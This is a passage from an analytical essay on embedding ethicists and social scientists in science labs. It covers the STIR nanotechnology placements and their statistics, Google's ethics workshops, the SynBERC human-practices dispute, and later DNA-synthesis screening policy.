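Nanotechnology suited such a test because the field was young, Congress had asked for social research to be part of it, and federal funding was growing quickly, from $116 million in 1997 to $960 million in 2004. A 2001 report by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) estimated the field's likely economic impact at more than $1 trillion by 2015. *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) cites this forecast as one of the pressures to develop the field quickly, since officials feared that other countries would do so first.

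Officials also feared public opposition. It had cost the nuclear power industry enormous sums, and many people blamed public distrust for disappointing profits from genetically modified crops. Six days after the president signed the nanotechnology law, Philip Bond of the Department of Commerce said the government had to address ethical issues early "as a business proposition". This rationale gives a government much more reason to pay for work that reassures the public than for work that might turn the public against a product.

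The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act became law on 3 December 2003 and authorised $3.7 billion over four years. It directed the national programme to speed up the use of nanotechnology in industry. It also called for ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", to be "considered during the development of nanotechnology". The Act did not specify who should consider them or with what authority. It listed four means: a research programme on societal concerns, related activities at the nanotechnology research centres, public discussions, and "insofar as possible, integrating" societal research with the technical work.

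Fisher and Mahajan thought the integration clause was the radical part of the Act. The rest of the Act would have let ethicists work next door to engineers for years without affecting them. The political theorist Langdon Winner had warned a House committee about this in April 2003, with the genome project's ethics programme in mind. The same committee voted down an amendment that would have reserved at least 5 percent of the money for research on societal and ethical implications. The Act therefore required integration without the protected funding that the genome programme had, though that programme had little integration. Fisher and Mahajan concluded that the Act could become either a new way of developing technology or a "sideshow" that helped nanotechnology overcome public wariness.

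In 2005 the NSF began funding two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society. David Guston directed the one at Arizona State, which became the base for the laboratory placements, so the scholars had an academic affiliation outside the laboratories they visited.

### Questioning one decision at a time

Erik Fisher, later the lead author of *Mapping the Integrative Field*, developed the method as a doctoral student at the University of Colorado. He spent 33 months in the university's Thermal and Nanotechnology Laboratory, studying how a laboratory could put the integration clause into practice. Roop Mahajan, who wrote about the Act with Fisher, ran the laboratory, so Fisher had a sympathetic host.

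He called the approach *midstream modulation*, meaning the adjustment of laboratory work while it is under way. The work is midstream because it happens after funders decide which research to support (upstream) and before regulators and buyers decide what to do with the results (downstream).

Fisher's framework has three stages. In *de facto* modulation, money, habit, equipment and social values already shape researchers' choices, whether or not anyone notices. Modulation becomes *reflexive* when researchers notice these influences and their own part in them, and *deliberate* when they take the influences into account in their decisions. Awareness is supposed to come before changes in practice, but researchers can understand what influences their work without changing what they do.

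The visiting scholar moved researchers through these stages using the *decision protocol*, a sheet of paper divided into quarters. The scholar and a researcher filled it in together repeatedly as the work went on. *Laboratory Engagements* (Fisher, 2008) describes a doctoral student who needed a catalyst to start growing carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon, inside a fibre.

| Part of the sheet | What it covers | The student's decision |
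|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | A situation that calls for a decision | Can nanotubes grow in a fibre? |
| Considerations | Anything that bears on the choice | No known application, curiosity, the fibre's size and properties, the experimental procedure |
| Alternatives | The courses of action the researcher can see | At first only ferrocene, later "maybe ferrofluid" |
| Outcomes | What the researcher does | Ferrocene failed and ferrofluid worked |

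Anthony Stavrianakis, an anthropologist whom Fisher later trained, retells the story in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*. The laboratory director had specified only one material, an iron compound called ferrocene. The student remarked that it was "messy", and he and Fisher discussed its problems and possible alternatives over several weeks. He replaced it with ferrofluid, a liquid containing suspended magnetic particles, which was better for the environment and also saved the experiment. The student's 2007 dissertation reports growth inside fibres as narrow as 50 micrometres.

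Fisher probably influenced this decision, because the student had said he could think only of ferrocene. But the student's experiment had failed, so he needed a new idea anyway, and the new catalyst gave everyone what they wanted.

Fisher worked in this way with three researchers over twelve weeks. All three became more aware of the choices in their work, and two who had resisted at first came to support the exercise. Only the nanotube student changed his practice. He altered his experimental set-up and waste disposal as well as the catalyst, and he drew up safety rules.

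In a separate exercise at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Fisher found that scientists considered even discussing the drawbacks of their work risky. One warned against going over to the "dark side" of science, and there was concern that raising worries would provoke unhelpful decisions from above. Fisher's protocol removes that fear by leaving every decision with the researchers, which may be why researchers tolerated it.

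### Thirty placements

In April 2009 the NSF awarded $540,000 over three years for a larger test, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*, a page by CSPO, the Arizona State consortium behind the project, describes a plan for ten doctoral students to each study two laboratories, one at home and one abroad. After the first year, Fisher and Guston's *STIR* (2010) listed 14 completed placements, four of them at Arizona State.

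A scholar first watched how the laboratory made decisions, then went through the protocol regularly with some of the researchers, reported her observations to the group and kept watching for changes. Hosts were often wary, and some called the visitors spies. The director of one genetics laboratory told Shannon Conley, a political scientist, "We don't really make decisions around here." *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) reports that one of the people she worked with there later finished an exercise by exclaiming, "I guess this really is a decision!"

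The project grew to 30 placements in 13 countries. According to Fisher's final report to the NSF, reposted on Grantome, researchers came to see their work differently in 93 percent of the placements, deliberated more about values in 83 percent, and adjusted their procedures or research directions in 66 percent.

The report gives these three results as percentages of 30 placements, which correspond to 28, 25 and 20 placements. (Twenty is 66.7 percent, so the report seems to have dropped the decimals.) The scholars could choose whether to use the protocol. They used it frequently in 11 placements, infrequently in 11 and not at all in 8. Among the 22 placements that used it, 95 percent recorded more deliberation and 90 percent recorded adjustments, which makes 21 and 20 placements. Among the other 8, half recorded more deliberation and none recorded adjustments, which brings the totals to the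 overall 25 and 20. All 11 frequent users recorded adjustments, so 9 of the 11 infrequent users must have too.

| Use of the protocol | Placements | More deliberation on values | Practical adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | not given separately | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | not given separately | 9 |
| All users | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| None | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 20 |

The difference between 20 of 22 and 0 of 8 is too large to explain by chance. There are about 30 million ways to pick 20 placements out of 30, and only 231 of them fall entirely within the 22 that used the protocol. If the adjustments had been distributed at random, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 130,000. The difference between frequent and infrequent use is much less impressive, although Fisher's final report calls the frequent users' perfect score the most striking result. Only two placements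 used the protocol without an adjustment, and chance alone would put both in the infrequent group about one time in four.

Selection is a bigger problem than luck. Each scholar chose whether to use the protocol instead of being assigned it at random, and the choice may have depended on how the placement was going. A scholar can get through many sheets in a laboratory that makes time for her, but may give up on them in one that avoids her. The welcoming laboratory is probably also more willing to change. If 20 of the 30 laboratories would have adjusted something for any thoughtful visitor, and scholars abandoned the protocol in 8 of the other 10, the table would look the same even though the protocol had no effect.

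The protocol was also the means of detecting changes. A scholar who fills in a sheet every week has a record of what the researcher planned and can easily spot a departure from it. Without the sheets, she has to notice the change some other way, and a scholar who preferred another method may not have been looking for changes in procedure. Some of the gap in the table could therefore come from differences in record-keeping.

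The scholars recorded the outcomes of their own placements. Fisher, who had designed the protocol, mentored all ten doctoral students and helped several with their dissertations. The scholars knew what their director hoped to find, which could have influenced what they recorded even if no one invented results. The placements were also not fully independent, since the plan gave each student two. If four or five people account for the 8 placements without the protocol, the comparison partly reflects differences between people, and the figure of 1 in 130,000 is much too small.

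All 30 laboratories had a visiting scholar, so the table compares different ways of running a placement, not laboratories with and without a scholar. The evidence that the visits themselves made a difference comes from observing each laboratory before and after the questioning began.

### What the laboratories changed

The term "adjustment" covers very different changes, and most of the published examples helped the host laboratory or put little burden on it. One laboratory shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours. Another found a new approach to an experiment that had failed. In a placement by Paul Ellwood, a management scholar, a researcher was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. He had found nothing in the wet part of the cycle. After a session with the protocol, he turned to the dry part, where the results were much more revealing. That finding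 may matter to people who use the plates, but it was also a result the researcher wanted.

Some changes concerned safety or the public. Daan Schuurbiers, a Dutch philosopher, asked critical questions about safety during a talk to his host group, and after a heated debate several people began wearing lab coats again. One of them had already been considering it but had worried that it would look odd, so Schuurbiers seems to have given him an excuse. Conley's first laboratory started a newsletter for patients.

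The closest example to a sacrifice comes from an environmental engineering laboratory that was throwing nanomaterials into the municipal waste. When Bastien Miorin, a master's student in political science, raised the matter, a researcher called the discussion "a waste of time" and dismissed the idea that the public might be concerned. Soon afterwards, the researcher stopped using the municipal waste and called a meeting to decide whether the material was hazardous. The group could not decide. The change was small, but it is better evidence of influence than the 15 hours because the researcher had resisted it and gained nothing obvious from it.

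None of these examples shows a laboratory giving up a project. The philosopher Federica Lucivero came closest to addressing a laboratory's aims when she told her American host group that it was justifying its long-term research with two contradictory visions. The director thanked her, accepted that there might be a tension, and suggested that it might soon be time to reconsider the research agenda.

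A year and a half after Schuurbiers left his second laboratory, its director said that only the changes related to the graduate student's own research motivations had lasted. This is one director's impression, but it fits the other examples. Visitors can get a laboratory to do something its members already half wanted to do, but changes that nobody there wanted for their own reasons tend to disappear when the visitor leaves.

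Fisher would not regard this as a failure. According to Stavrianakis, one aim of the project was to "give the lie" to the belief that social scientists slow research down. The aim was sensible, because few laboratories that held this belief would admit one. Fisher's final report concludes that scientific creativity and responsiveness to society can reinforce each other, and the examples support this. But a search for cases where the two agree will reveal little about cases where they conflict.

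### A placement in Basel

Stavrianakis was one of the ten doctoral students. His Swiss placement was in a Basel laboratory, close to several large drug companies, that engineered biological pathways to make valuable chemicals. The researchers assured him that ethics mattered in science, but they took ethics to be about stem cells. Because they worked on bacteria and cell-free systems, they thought their own research raised no ethical issues. When he asked one of them whether his work needed any justification beyond curiosity and fun, the man said, "I don't need any justification," and left.

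His article centres on an episode with a postdoctoral researcher he calls Giovanni, who was improving a process for making the precursor of an antibiotic to treat drug-resistant infections. Stavrianakis took out a blank protocol sheet, as he did more than a hundred times in Basel, and asked how the drug would reach the market. Giovanni answered that few companies were investing in antibiotics, but that they would invest once resistance became serious. Asked for alternatives, he said that the laboratory could make enough of the product for clinical trials and look for a drug company as a partner. It could also approach cosmetics companies, because the drug worked against acne.

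Within one conversation, the purpose of the research had changed from saving lives to clearing skin, and Giovanni saw no conflict between the two. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave Giovanni a copy, hoping to prompt further thought. About a week later, Giovanni said a large local drug company had hired him.

Giovanni's plan may have been reasonable, since money from a cosmetics company might have sustained work on an unprofitable antibiotic. But the protocol did not lead him to ask whether the plan served the original aim. He already knew his constraints and options, and the sheet helped him set them out neatly. Stavrianakis concluded that the method had turned him from a collaborator into an "actant", a mere mechanism for modifying what other people do. He could reflect the laboratory's reasoning back to it but had no place to contribute his own.

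The disagreement surfaced at a workshop in 2010. A Dutch philosopher named Daan (evidently Daan Schuurbiers) distinguished *first-order* learning, in which scientists get better at pursuing their existing aims, from *second-order* learning, in which they examine the values and theories behind those aims. He described a student who had chosen a mouse gene over a human one because of where the human gene came from. Fisher found the case potentially interesting but wanted to know whether it had led to anything. "If there are consequences, I care, if there is a problem, I care," he said. Stavrianakis took this to mean that reflection counted only if it changed laboratory practice, which tied the visitors' work to the host's goals.

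Fisher's challenge can also be read as good scientific discipline. He refused to count a scientist's thoughtful remark as a result, and a less demanding director would have reported more successes. But he also thought that science had come to treat its means as ends, and he worried that the project might be "simply doing the modern project better".

Fisher and Guston give a more favourable picture of Stavrianakis's fieldwork, which also included an American laboratory. They report that one of his participants at first saw talk of ethics as a threat to her research, but later said she could imagine situations in which ethics and natural science "work well together". Both accounts can be true, because Fisher and Guston count her greater comfort with ethics as a result, while Stavrianakis wanted the two sides to find a problem that neither could have named alone.

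In the table, every frequent user of the sheet recorded an adjustment. That group presumably includes him, since he took the sheet out more than a hundred times, even though he judged that his collaboration had reached an impasse.

The Basel laboratory found its visitor harmless and continued its work as before. It had no critics to appease and does not seem to have used him for protection, so calling the placement co-optation would be too strong. Ana Viseu, a social scientist who worked at a nanotechnology facility at Cornell University, has also written critically about her position there.

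### Two assessments from inside

*An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering* (Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues, 2019) reviews the Arizona centre's record as a whole. It aims to assess the merits of social science that produces ordinary scholarship and also adds to scientists' capacity to reflect on public values and respond to them. Two of its five authors, Fisher and the centre's director, Guston, knew the centre's work better than an outsider would, but they were also judging their own work. The choice of measure matters too, because a laboratory's capacity to respond can grow without changing any of its decisions.

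Links between nanotechnology and social science have weakened since then. One goal of a later workshop of the federal National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) was "reinvigorating networks" with social scientists.

A more recent attempt took place at Google. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 70 workshops that the company held for its engineering teams between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. The workshops aimed to develop *moral imagination*, the ability to see that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views. Over one or two days, participants worked through a story about their own technology's future and played the parts of users, regulators or people who wanted to misuse it. They then discussed whose interests were at stake and wrote commitments for the team's planning documents.

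Lange and colleagues studied facilitators' notes and workshop materials, interviewed facilitators and some of the participants, and drew on observations of 10 workshops. They looked for moments when the discussion went well or broke down, and sorted the breakdowns into 24 types. Their study was not a trial. Teams volunteered, there was no comparison group, and nobody systematically checked whether teams kept their commitments. All seven authors worked for Google during the research, and the three who still do own shares in its parent company. Lange and colleagues reasonably describe their conclusions as hypotheses.

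Their central idea is that engineers engage with ethics only if they find the exercise and the people running it credible. They call this *epistemic trust*, which was easy to lose. In one workshop, the lead facilitator made a mistake about a system's architecture, and several engineers visibly withdrew until a colleague with more technical knowledge corrected it. In another, a senior manager spoke first and presented the ethical considerations as justifications for decisions already made, while the junior staff stayed quiet. The facilitators then began collecting written answers before anyone spoke, and by the afternoon junior engineers were challenging the manager.

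Trust can also lead to co-optation. Facilitators gain it partly by showing that ethics supports the team's goals. If engineers take this as approval of those goals, the workshop makes the project look more legitimate without changing it. Lange and colleagues found that this tension persisted, and doubt that any workshop can resolve a conflict between commercial pressure and social values. Facilitators who know the technology well may also accept the engineers' view of a problem too readily.

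The commitments had a similar weakness. When teams wrote them into planning documents, the issues tended to come up again later, whereas workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect afterward. But a commitment that fits into a project plan is unlikely to threaten the project. Teams facing a major launch also tended to postpone the workshop, just when it might have mattered most. In principle the workshops invited teams to ask whether they should pursue an aim at all, but none of the five episodes that the study recounts in detail ends with a team abandoning one.

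### What the trials add

STIR's main advance over single case histories is that it reported how many placements had no recorded practical adjustments (ten of 30). Repeating the method in many laboratories also showed that it could work for scholars other than Fisher, who invented it. But none of these projects assigned scholars to laboratories at random or had outsiders judge the changes.

The trials provide weak evidence that embedding leads hosts to make decisions against their own interest. The laboratory that stopped throwing nanomaterials into the municipal waste accepted some inconvenience, but hosts could welcome most of the recorded changes, and all the practical changes were routine in Selznick's sense.

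In the STIR placements, a federal grant supported the project and the scholars chose their own methods, but the laboratories controlled access and decided on every change. Google's facilitators had less independence, because the company employed them and the teams decided whether to take part.

STIR has a good record of published criticism. Stavrianakis severely criticized the project and gave an unflattering account of his host laboratory, and he thanked Fisher and the laboratory's members for their generosity. The Google study openly reports the limits of the workshops, but it keeps the teams anonymous, so readers cannot tell which products the teams discussed.

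The test of open disagreement hardly applies to STIR, because its scholars asked questions, made no formal recommendations, and left after about twelve weeks. A laboratory that disliked a suggestion could ignore it without overruling anyone. Fisher probably could not have gained access to so many laboratories on other terms.

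## A disputed case history from synthetic biology

Anthony Stavrianakis, the anthropologist whose questions made little difference in Basel, also spent about five years in a much more ambitious unit within the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), a group of university laboratories led from the University of California, Berkeley. The unit's leader, the anthropologist Paul Rabinow, ran one of the centre's official lines of research rather than visiting for twelve weeks, and he told its scientists what he thought they should do about security. The centre replaced him in 2010, and a year later he and its director were giving opposite explanations of why.

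SynBERC aimed to turn biology into an engineering discipline. Its scientists designed standard genetic parts that others could combine inside living cells, roughly as technicians assemble a computer from components. Jay Keasling, a chemical engineer at Berkeley, directed the centre, which also included laboratories at MIT, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere. The NSF supported it from 2006 to 2016.

### The funder's condition

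The NSF required SynBERC to study the ethical, security and social sides of its work. Security was an obvious worry. Law enforcement agencies had taken an interest in the field since the anthrax attacks of 2001, and synthetic biologists were promising to make organisms easy to engineer and to share the materials and know-how widely. Gaymon Bennett (2011) adds in *Bio-fabrication* that American and European research agencies were eager for the field's practical benefits and wanted scholars to deal with ethics, security "and, frankly, public relations". Bennett founded the unit with Rabinow, his doctoral supervisor, so this is a participant's opinion, but it fits what Philip Bond had said in 2003 about addressing the ethics of nanotechnology "as a business proposition".

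The NSF had no settled idea of what the unit should do, so Rabinow and Bennett largely defined its role themselves. In late 2006 human practices became one of the centre's four core research thrusts, alongside genetic parts, devices made from those parts, and the host cells that run them.

According to *SynBERC:Human Practice*, an early page on OpenWetWare, a wiki for biologists, the unit had two halves. Rabinow's group at Berkeley studied ethics and "ontology", meaning what kind of things synthetic biologists were making. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT, was responsible for the applied work on intellectual property and on security, environmental and health risks. Rabinow lost his position in a dispute about security, which in this early plan was mainly Oye's subject. But Rabinow led the whole unit, and his own laboratory also listed security among its topics.

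### Collaboration among equals

*From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice* (Rabinow and Bennett, 2007) describes earlier bioethics as working either upstream or downstream of research. Review boards approved studies before they began, and ELSI scholars tried to limit harm from the results. Neither arrangement gave ethicists a part in the research itself. Rabinow and Bennett also rejected the approach of the President's Council on Bioethics under Leon Kass, which began from fixed features of human life and asked whether a technology threatened them. They thought this approach left ethicists unable to learn anything from biology.

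They thought that to collaborate, biologists, anthropologists and ethicists would all have to examine and adjust their "basic work habits", and that observation, advice and submission to oversight were not enough. The paper called ethics an "integral and co-equal" component of SynBERC.

The unit was supposed to produce what Rabinow called *equipment*, a practice that joins a claim about what is true, a feeling and an ethical aim. The paper's example is protection for research subjects. The claim was that people are autonomous. The feeling was outrage at the Tuskegee experiments, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The aim was to prevent such abuse by requiring free and informed consent. Rabinow and Bennett admitted that they did not yet know what equipment synthetic biology would need.

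They proposed three principles for designing it. *Emergence* means that some problems of a new field appear only as the work goes on, so ethicists have to be there to notice them. *Flourishing*, from the Greek *eudaemonia*, requires ethicists to ask whether the research contributes to a good life, a much wider question than whether it is safe. *Remediation* means turning a vague difficulty into a clearly stated problem that people can work on.

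Berkeley's page on the same wiki, OpenWetWare's *Rabinow lab*, raised the question of flourishing with SynBERC's scientists by asking what it meant to be a scientist today, and how their work fitted together "in more than careerism and stock options". The question was fair, as the centre later listed eight start-up companies among its achievements, but it was not a tactful way to begin a collaboration.

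The 2007 paper's best example of criticism improving the science concerns artemisinin, a malaria drug that Keasling's laboratory had found a way to make in engineered microbes. Public health experts feared that doctors would overuse a cheap supply of the drug on its own and breed resistance. Rabinow and Bennett reported that the scientists accepted this concern and were designing for combined treatments. But the concern did not come from the unit, and the scientists already had good reason to want the drug to keep working. The paper also wrongly says that artemisinin comes from the bark of a Chinese tree rather than from sweet wormwood. Google's engineers lost confidence in a facilitator over a mistake of about this size.

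The unit hoped to "redirect" scientific practice in real time, through mutual reflection and without laying down moral codes. This assumed that the biologists would want to reflect, and the unit had no authority to fall back on if they did not.

### The break of 2010 and 2011

Jennifer Gollan interviewed both sides for a *New York Times* article of 22 October 2011, which the campaign group GM Watch reposted as *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011). She reports that in March 2010 the NSF found parts of SynBERC's security and risk research to be "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental" and added that "a change in leadership will be necessary to facilitate significant progress".

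About six months later Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and SynBERC's strategic director, replaced Rabinow. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011. Three of his doctoral students also left their research positions at the centre.

The NSF, which had required SynBERC to have an ethics unit, now judged the unit's work and asked for a new leader. Its requirement protected the unit's existence, but not its leader or the questions he asked. In the genome project, by contrast, the law had protected the ethics grants from the host's director.

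The word "observational" describes only part of what Rabinow and Bennett had offered. In 2007 they wrote that "engaged observation" might contribute to the science. But they had also promised to redirect practice, and the NSF was holding them to that promise.

Reviewers with engineering backgrounds may also have undervalued work that an anthropologist would have considered productive. Oye, Palmer and Evans (2019), in *Designing Institutions and Processes to Enable Integrative Programs on the Societal Aspects*, later advised the NSF to include social scientists and humanities scholars with experience of integrated work on its site visit teams, and to "expect and embrace" lasting tension over whether such research is relevant. All three had been SynBERC investigators, and their advice suggests that they thought the reviews were inadequate.

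According to Gollan, the NSF had granted SynBERC about $23.3 million, and Rabinow received about $723,000 over five years. His sum is about 3 percent of the grant, but that is not the unit's share of the budget. Oye and his co-authors put social science and humanities work at about 10 percent of the centre's NSF money at first, which is twice the genome project's minimum. It is also unclear whether the $723,000 was all for Rabinow himself or also paid for students and research costs. About $145,000 a year would be generous as extra pay for a professor, but small as a research group's budget. The figures therefore don't establish whether Rabinow did too little work or was underfunded.

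### The two accounts

Most of the disagreement in Gollan's article concerns four points. Kevin Costa, who appears in the table, was SynBERC's administrative director.

| Point in dispute | Rabinow's account | The centre's account |
|---|---|---|
| Security advice | He proposed practical measures in memos, papers and private conversations with Keasling, and the centre largely ignored them | Keasling said that Rabinow failed to communicate his plans or carry them out |
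| A handbook | His work was not difficult to understand | Costa said that Rabinow never wrote a practical handbook that scientists or companies could follow |
| Advice on talking to the public in a disaster | This was not his responsibility | Costa said that partner companies asked for it and never got it |
| The threat | Someone could buy harmless-looking DNA sequences and build a deadly virus | Keasling called a terrorist's use of a DNA company "kind of far-fetched" |

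Rabinow said he resigned because the scientists were indifferent to their responsibility to the society that funded them. "It had begun to worry me how profoundly irresponsible these guys are," he told Gollan. Stavrianakis, who also resigned, rejected the centre's assurances that everything was under control. SynBERC replied that it used the same DNA and proteins that biologists had used since the 1970s, and Keasling said that synthetic biologists policed themselves diligently. An NSF spokeswoman declined to discuss the disagreement or the reasons for recommending a new leader.

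Costa gave the most useful testimony. He said the centre had wanted to carry out security proposals but "there wasn't a champion to step up", and he named both Keasling and Rabinow as possible champions. He said the scientists were looking to Rabinow to lead, while Rabinow was waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. Costa worked for the centre, so he is more credible for having included its director in his criticism. His account also doesn't depend on either side having acted in bad faith.

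But Keasling had more power than Rabinow to end the wait. He ran the centre and could have told its laboratories to adopt a security measure, or at least pressed them hard, while Rabinow could only propose one. Rabinow could have written the handbook without anyone's permission, though, and he did not explain in his reply to Gollan why he hadn't.

### Rabinow and Bennett's diagnosis

Rabinow and Bennett (2012), in *Designing Human Practices*, recount their experiment and what the publisher calls "its rejection". They blame the "micro-politics" of the centre. Sharp (2012), in *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, summarises the book for the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group critical of the field. In Sharp's summary, scientists met Rabinow and Bennett's concerns with dismissal, lack of interest and at times open hostility. Sharp calls Rabinow's removal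 "mysterious and largely unexplained", which is a little strong, because the NSF had given a brief reason in its review.

Bennett's dissertation makes the more detailed argument. From January 2010 to March 2011 he directed human practices at the BIOFAB, a facility that tried to manufacture standard genetic parts on a large scale. Its two directors never settled what his role was. One said publicly that Bennett kept the bioengineers "from slipping into nerd rapture", while the other said, in a much less public setting, that he wanted Bennett around only because it was "useful".

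He concluded that scholars in his position face a *double bind*, in which meeting one demand means failing another. Funders invite them to examine the science critically, but also expect them to endorse its basic promise that technical progress will bring prosperity, health and security. Scientists then reduce ethics to reassuring people through communication and public education. Rabinow may therefore have seen Costa's complaint about the missing advice for companies as a request for public relations, while Costa wanted help with a practical problem. The companies had a point, though, because people near a laboratory accident would need clear information quickly.

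Stavrianakis reached a similar conclusion in his dissertation, *Flourishing and Discordance*, which compares SynBERC with his STIR placement in Basel. He argues that in both places, funders and scientists demanded a change in the ethics of bioscience while undermining it. The comparison is valuable because the two methods differed so much. STIR had a fixed protocol and did not question the laboratory's goals, whereas Rabinow's group had no fixed method and questioned those goals. But both were observed by the same disappointed participant, who had worked closely with Rabinow and Bennett.

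When SynBERC's research director expressed regret that the experiment had not succeeded, Bennett "vehemently disagreed". He argued that the group had worked through difficulties, diagnosed them and learned how to design a better experiment. By that standard, almost any honestly reported failure is a success. That may be reasonable for anthropology, but the NSF was paying for a change in how biologists handled risk.

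Bennett also concedes more than Rabinow did in the newspaper. He had known from earlier work on stem cells that elite American bioscientists were unlikely to take up this kind of collaboration because they had little incentive to. He blames the outcome partly on unequal status and authority, and partly on the "trained capacities and incapacities" of both biologists and social scientists.

### The Practices thrust under new leaders

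Under Endy the unit became the Practices thrust, later called Policy and Practices. Megan Palmer, based in Stanford's bioengineering department, became its deputy director. The name *human practices* remained in use mainly in iGEM, a student competition that had adopted it in 2008, according to iGEM's *Human Practices History* (2017).

The new leaders asked scientists which social questions interested or worried them, and trained them in safety, security and intellectual property. In their 2013 conference abstract, *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC*, Palmer and Endy also promised to evaluate how far these programmes "succeed – and fail" in improving practice. They wanted scientists to take responsibility for doing their work well, whereas Rabinow had asked scientists to examine what their work was for.

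In *Building the Future with Biology*, the centre's own account of its ten years, Bernstein reports that the thrust set up a year-long fellowship for future leaders of the field, worked with regulators on the release of engineered organisms, and helped SynBERC's scientists build in safety features, such as cells that die outside their intended host. Bernstein describes the change from the earlier period as a shift in focus from broad structures of engagement to direct collaboration with scientists, and the policy chapter does not mention the dispute.

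In 2015 two laboratories came to the unit for advice, which seldom happened to Rabinow. John Dueber's laboratory at Berkeley and Vincent Martin's at Concordia University in Montreal had worked out steps by which yeast could turn sugar into morphine. Oye says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that both laboratories asked him and two colleagues for recommendations on the risks as they submitted their papers. Scientific American's *Home Brew Opiates Demonstrate the Wild and Woolies of Synthetic Biology* also reports that the scientists contacted them before publication. Dueber was affiliated with SynBERC, and Oye became its director of policy and practices.

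Oye and his colleagues recommended yeast strains that would be less useful to criminals, tighter laboratory security, screening of DNA orders for opiate-producing sequences, and licences for the strains. But the laboratories had already done the research when they asked for this advice, and they published their papers. Oye told the *Los Angeles Times* that the technical precautions should come beforehand, because "Afterwards, it's too late." The request shows that the scientists trusted him, and it gave regulators a warning, but it is weaker evidence that he changed what the laboratories did.

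### The Engineering Biology Research Consortium

When SynBERC's grant ended in 2016, its community moved into the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a non-profit partnership of universities, companies and government bodies. EBRC is "committed to advancing engineering biology", and security is one of its four areas of work. The safety unit is therefore still part of an organisation that promotes the technology.

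Much of EBRC's security work concerns companies that make DNA to order. Its *Security & Engineering Biology* describes a project to test these companies with different kinds of customers and sequences to learn how they screen orders. Other projects aim to improve the screening tools and to agree on international best practices. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, went further and recommended that, from January 2026, the government require holders of federal grants to buy DNA only from suppliers that had passed an outside assessment of their screening.

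This is close to the danger that Rabinow described in 2011 and Keasling called far-fetched. Rabinow was right to take it seriously, but he may not have persuaded anyone. Endy had co-written a report on the governance of DNA synthesis in 2007, and Rabinow's group had written a response to the draft. Both men already knew of the concern, so the later screening work may owe little to either side of the quarrel.

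The consortium also teaches scientists to look for dangerous uses of their own research. Workshop participants learn how to "roughly assess" a project for security concerns and where to report them, according to EBRC's *Malice Analysis* (2020). Scientists may accept such questions more readily from colleagues than from an anthropologist. But the workshops leave the decision with the person who most wants the project to continue.

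In May 2026 the consortium published *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026), a plan for sharing the federal government's scattered biological data, now that AI has made combining them more consequential. It proposes common technical terms, a pilot scheme to unify access, and one tiered set of rules to replace each agency's own. The stated purpose is to keep the American bioeconomy competitive and secure. These goals overlap when poor rules both slow useful research and leave dangerous data exposed. The plan gives less guidance on what to do when the goals conflict.

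### Narrower questions and influence

The unit's later leaders asked fewer questions about the purpose of synthetic biology and seem to have had more effect on its practice. Oye and colleagues report that the unit's share of the centre's NSF money rose from about 10 to about 25 percent, and that many of its working relationships outlasted the centre. The centre would have had little reason to let that share grow so much if it had wanted the unit only for appearances.

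Narrowing the questions may have helped, but other things had changed too. By 2015 scientists could edit genes much more easily, and they were discussing gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. They could now name risks that had sounded speculative in 2008 and link them to particular laboratories. Leaders who asked the same questions as Rabinow might have found a more receptive audience.

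Of the two people who replaced the outsider, Endy was certainly an insider, since he helped to run the centre, but Oye was less clearly one. Oye was a political scientist who had worked on the unit's applied questions from early on, so the change partly shifted emphasis from one half of the unit to the other. Comparing the two halves could also test the case for narrow questions, which would be much stronger if Oye's work had already changed laboratory decisions before 2010, under the same director and funder.

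The new unit also depended on more than the scientists' goodwill. Oye and his co-authors write that, for credibility inside the centre, it relied heavily on SynBERC's industrial advisory group, whose members understood the need for serious work on risk. It also had to raise outside money. They call the arrangement "integrated but unequal", in contrast to the "co-equal" component of 2007. In Selznick's terms, the unit had gained the backing of people whom the host could not easily ignore. But companies that hope to sell engineered organisms will back work on safety and regulation more readily than work on whether anyone should make the organisms at all.

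Oye and colleagues recommend combining SynBERC's integration with the greater autonomy and funding of the nanotechnology centres. Those centres had secure multi-year budgets and chose their own topics, but their distance from the laboratories kept them from influencing the technology's direction. The proposal is sensible, although hosts may be less willing to accept a well-funded unit that they cannot direct.

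### What one contested case can establish

SynBERC shows that formal equality does not guarantee influence. Rabinow had a core research thrust and a funder that insisted on ethics, and by his own account the centre still ignored his advice. A single case cannot show how often this happens, or separate the effects of Rabinow's manner, the scientists' indifference and the NSF's preference for practical results, which were all present at once.

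By Rabinow's own account, his unit never got the centre to change a decision against its own interest. The later unit has a better record of practical help, but the opiate papers were still published, and safer organisms are also easier to sell. The centre's leaders and the NSF were in control. Rabinow could lose the thrust and keep his Berkeley professorship, but his students gave up research positions when they left.

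The unit has a good record of published criticism. Bennett submitted his dissertation in spring 2011, while Rabinow, who chaired the examining committee, was still a researcher at SynBERC. SynBERC replaced the unit's leader after the NSF's critical review in 2010, and a year before the quarrel reached the newspapers. It kept the unit, however, and later gave it a larger share of the money. This is hard to describe as simple co-optation, though by the time the unit grew, it no longer pressed SynBERC about its purpose.

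Rabinow's memos to Keasling and the full NSF review of March 2010 could settle much of the remaining dispute. Keasling's claim that Rabinow failed to communicate would be hard to believe if the memos propose specific security measures. If they mostly discuss equipment and remediation, Costa was right to ask for a handbook.

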